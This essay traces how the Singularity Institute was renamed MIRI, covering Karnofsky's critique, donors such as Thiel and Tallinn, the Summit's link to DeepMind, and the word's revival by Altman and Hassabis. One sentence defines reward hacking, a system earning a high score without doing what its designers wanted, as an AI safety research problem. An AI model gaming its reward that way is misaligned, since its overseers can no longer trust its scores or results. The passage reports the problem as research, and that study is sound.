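The rest of the critique was about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, set itself no clear targets, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

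None of these complaints was about the word "singularity", so a new name would not have fixed the problems. Nor did Karnofsky hold Kurzweil against the institute. When supporters cited Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as endorsers, he doubted that either man shared its views, and he agreed with what he had seen of both men's views on safety and innovation. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not answered clearly in writing. This admission is stronger evidence than the stories about the name because it was against Muehlhauser's interest.

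### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky gave a more complicated account four years later, when he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that a broad variety of people had described the institute's views as "wacky" and "silly". He had reasoned that if so few people accepted an idea, the relevant experts probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to write down.

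Karnofsky had also distrusted the community around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He liked its style of argument, but thought its members were difficult to work with, worse than most at running organisations, and too ready to draw extraordinary conclusions from a few pages of theory. Members accused him of rejecting their ideas because the ideas sounded absurd. He said he had watched himself for this bias and had other reasons, but allowed that it might have been a factor, even a major one.

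The mockery therefore affected him indirectly. He treated other people's laughter at the institute as a sign of what experts knew, though he didn't laugh at it himself.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. This is the best evidence that the subject's reputation put researchers off, because he had publicly favoured the opposite explanation. However, it is second-hand, and he did not say whether Kurzweil, killer robots or the institute had made the subject embarrassing.

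Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that aligning a machine's values with ours was a problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. No AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools and agents. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that almost no one had thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, as the institute was now called.

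Timing, as well as better presentation, may explain why the institute's argument got a hearing when an Oxford philosopher repeated it. Neural nets were advancing quickly in 2014, and Bart Selman thought this progress had changed his colleagues' minds. Karnofsky also gave it some weight. He had come to suspect that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, would make agents easier to build than tools.

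In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to a programme of research grants on AI safety. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and promised another $3.75 million the next year. The grants were partly a belated reward for having been right, but Karnofsky also thought that MIRI had become a better organisation since his critique.

If the subject's reputation delayed this money by several years, the delay may not have done harm. *What Just Happened*, a LessWrong retrospective on AI alignment, criticises Karnofsky for being wrong for so long. Wei Dai replied that over a comparable period MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

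### Recruits and rich supporters

The institute had once used the word "singularity" to attract donors. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 appeal in which the institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way it knew to turn money into good. Ten years later, some readers of the naming discussion still thought the word was useful, because people who liked Kurzweil's forecasts would naturally come across the institute, and many of them were intelligent and already comfortable with strange ideas.

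It is hard to find many people who joined this way. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of these organisations posted on LessWrong in 2013, named Louie Helm, who became MIRI's deputy director, among several useful people who had come through the institute's writings about AI. The commenter added that there were not enough of them, and that Yudkowsky had turned to writing about rationality for that reason. The history's author, who had stumbled on the institute's website in 2005, conceded that the rationality essays were much better at attracting good people. The 2014 survey of LessWrong readers fits this, since a quarter of them had arrived through a Harry Potter story.

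Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's 2011 interview, between a third and a half of the $500,000 to $700,000 it raised that year. Pueyo writes that Thiel and Kurzweil had started the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the institute's support. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel gave because of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general, and not because he worried about unfriendly AI.

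The institute's other prominent backer was Jaan Tallinn of Skype, who later helped to found the centre in Cambridge. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had become a donor after failing to find one. They were trying to impress a sceptic, so they may have embellished the story. If it is accurate, Tallinn gave money because of the arguments, and would probably have done so whatever the institute was called.

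Transhumanism embarrassed some people, but it appealed to at least one wealthy donor. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, repeats the story that James Martin was "blown away" when Bostrom talked to him about existential risk and transhumanism. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The gift came well before the magazine covers, and Martin heard the ideas from Bostrom in person, so it was not a result of press coverage.

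Kurzweil's promise of immortality reached far more people than Yudkowsky's warnings did, but Kurzweil did not build a comparable community. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* raised this with Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who had compared belief in the singularity to religion. The participant asked why Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence if people wanted a technological religion and Kurzweil's was the obvious one to join. This may only be because Yudkowsky was trying to recruit colleagues, while Kurzweil was trying to sell books.

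### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

The institute told Karnofsky that the Summit made only a small profit, although a commenter in the naming discussion believed it provided a lot of the institute's revenue. *The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit mainly as publicity. By appearing on stage, famous technologists seemed to vouch for the institute's seriousness, even if they did not share its opinions.

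One of the speakers in 2010 was Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who founded the AI company DeepMind that year with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. His talk, listed in the notes to a DeepMind podcast (2019), was about using neuroscience to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person. Hassabis recalled that his business plan confused most of the investors he gave it to: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026).

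Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, nine times what he had given the institute in a year. Accounts differ slightly on where he and Hassabis met. An entry in LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, places the meeting at Yudkowsky's annual conference. Business Insider, relying on the *New York Times*, places it at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about why good players value the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel invited the founders back the next day. Both accounts can be true if the party was connected with the conference. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind reach Thiel and with inspiring one of its founders.

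Hassabis said that he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year, so he would quite possibly have found another way to meet him without the Summit. But the Summit was at least a convenient place for people who wanted to build AGI to meet the few people who would pay for it.

Thiel's stake in DeepMind became very valuable. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* uses company records to show that his fund held about 4.5 million of the company's 16.4 million shares, or 27 per cent, when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hassabis held 21 per cent. Tallinn explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round of investment, joined two later ones and ended up with about 1 per cent.

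AGI's fringe reputation, which put off Karnofsky, may even have helped DeepMind attract investment from Thiel. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was contrarian, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second of these reasons for stopping bizarre.

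The institute had a small part in launching DeepMind, a company that set out to build the kind of machine the institute feared. Its supporters cannot easily call this a success or a failure, because DeepMind's founders took the danger more seriously than most AI researchers of the time.

### The sale of the Summit

Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012 and, according to *The Singularity Wars*, the whole "Singularity" brand with it. The university and the Singularity Institute had almost nothing in common except that word. The Summit suited the university better, because most speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and only a few discussed the intelligence explosion. Even Kurzweil's connection with the institute was loose. He had sat on its board for several years, but a commenter who had seen the minutes thought he hadn't known he was a member for most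 of that time.

As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name, which MIRI said was to avoid "brand confusion" with the university. The deal was therefore the immediate cause of the change, and ridicule was at most a background cause. According to the 2012 request for suggestions, a change within the next year was very unlikely, so the sale seems to have hurried a decision that the staff were only beginning to consider. Their worries about the word "singularity" probably made them more willing to give it up.

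Concern about reputation more clearly influenced the choice of a new name. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" was deliberately vague, like the names of university departments. *The Singularity Wars* praised the name for avoiding two taboo phrases, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". Software companies had avoided the second since a slump in the field in the early 1990s, though few avoid it now.

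The organisation changed along with its name. MIRI's *March Newsletter* of 2013 announced that Michael Anissimov, who had handled its public communications, had left because of the sale and major changes in communications strategy. The first item after the director's greeting was about research workshops. At the first workshop, in November 2012, Yudkowsky and three others had worked on how a formal system could reason about the truth of its own statements without paradox. A second workshop was to last three weeks.

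At least one supporter approved. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* had found it strange that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it, and was now more likely to donate. The newsletter also reported that the winter fundraiser had raised $230,000, but this was not a response to the new name, since the fundraiser ended on 20 January, ten days before MIRI announced the change.

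### "Robust and beneficial"

Bostrom deliberately dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. Early in the book, he explained that people had used it in many confused senses and that it had picked up almost millenarian associations with a technological utopia. Since most of this had nothing to do with his argument, he preferred more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

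Karnofsky described a conference held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as another major influence on him. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before, brought AI researchers together with people who worked on the risks. The open letter that followed described research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" as important and timely. The letter mentioned neither the singularity nor superintelligence, but an accompanying document discussed machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It said that researchers disagreed about the chance of building such machines, but that "few would argue with great confidence that the probability is negligible".

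Many AI researchers signed the letter, a sharp departure from the AAAI panel's advice to reassure the public. The letter's broad wording made it easier to sign, because someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want reliable software. Karnofsky rightly did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, since it attracted signatures partly by leaving the most disputed question open.

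Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis in AI, most of the money had gone to 37 projects by late 2016. The thesis credits Yudkowsky and, "more importantly", Bostrom with bringing long-term worries about AI into the mainstream media. It came from a researcher who wanted to work on the problem, so it gives a sympathiser's view of the change from within the field.

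The fear of killer robots may also have helped by giving researchers a practical reason to show that they took safety seriously, even if they thought the public's fears were silly. Pueyo mentions an interpretation of Musk's gift as an attempt to head off bad publicity that might have held AI back. This is speculation about Musk, but thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed a second open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and one of the reasons they gave was the danger of a public backlash against AI.

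Gleiberman is much less friendly to the new vocabulary. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and says that "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" replaced "the Singularity" to create distance from the fringe rhetoric of early believers. The naming discussion partly supports her, because someone at the institute said openly that the old word was keeping useful people away. But Good had written about an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before most people had heard of a singularity, and the phrase distinguishes his idea from Kurzweil's. "AGI" refers to a kind of machine, not to what happens after someone builds it, so it isn't a synonym for "singularity".

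Her own evidence also suggests that the change began too early for the magazine covers to have caused it. She cites a 2002 paper in which James Hughes urged transhumanists to win public support by emphasising safety and fairness. Some people had also changed their minds. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, as Hagey notes, but later came to think it would probably be a disaster. That belief is a reason to talk about safety, whether or not doing so is good public relations.

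Academic histories agree with insiders about who mattered most. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned their philosophical worries into a technical programme. The 2016 paper named five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A student could work on reward hacking without holding any opinion about the singularity. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* puts more weight on institutions, describing how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prizes have sustained a community around effective altruism and existential risk. If that is right, the field grew more by giving interested people jobs and colleagues than through what newspapers called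 the idea.

Some scholars kept using the term "singularity". In 2015, the MIT Press published *The Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Murray Shanahan. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still listed long-standing concern about a "technological singularity" among the motives for AI safety, along with the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure.

### The word returns

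The heads of AI companies have since revived talk of the singularity. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. He argued that the change would feel gradual to people living through it, because they quickly get used to each new wonder and start to expect the next. He also wrote that companies should first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His account is close to Kurzweil's smooth curve, except that alignment, a technical problem from the Singularity Institute's agenda, has to be solved near the end.

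Hassabis also used the word again at Google's developer conference in 2026, while Google was announcing AI tools for scientists. He suggested that we are in the "foothills of the singularity", according to a headline collected in Feedbagel's *How to Build the Future*. When he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, he had a new company and a plan that confused investors. The word can do his reputation much less harm now that he has a Nobel Prize and runs one of the world's largest AI laboratories.

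Altman and Hassabis both sell the technology they are describing, and when they use the word "singularity" it is again mostly a promise. MIRI has kept the bland name it chose in 2013. When its leaders wanted the public's attention in 2025, they put the danger in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
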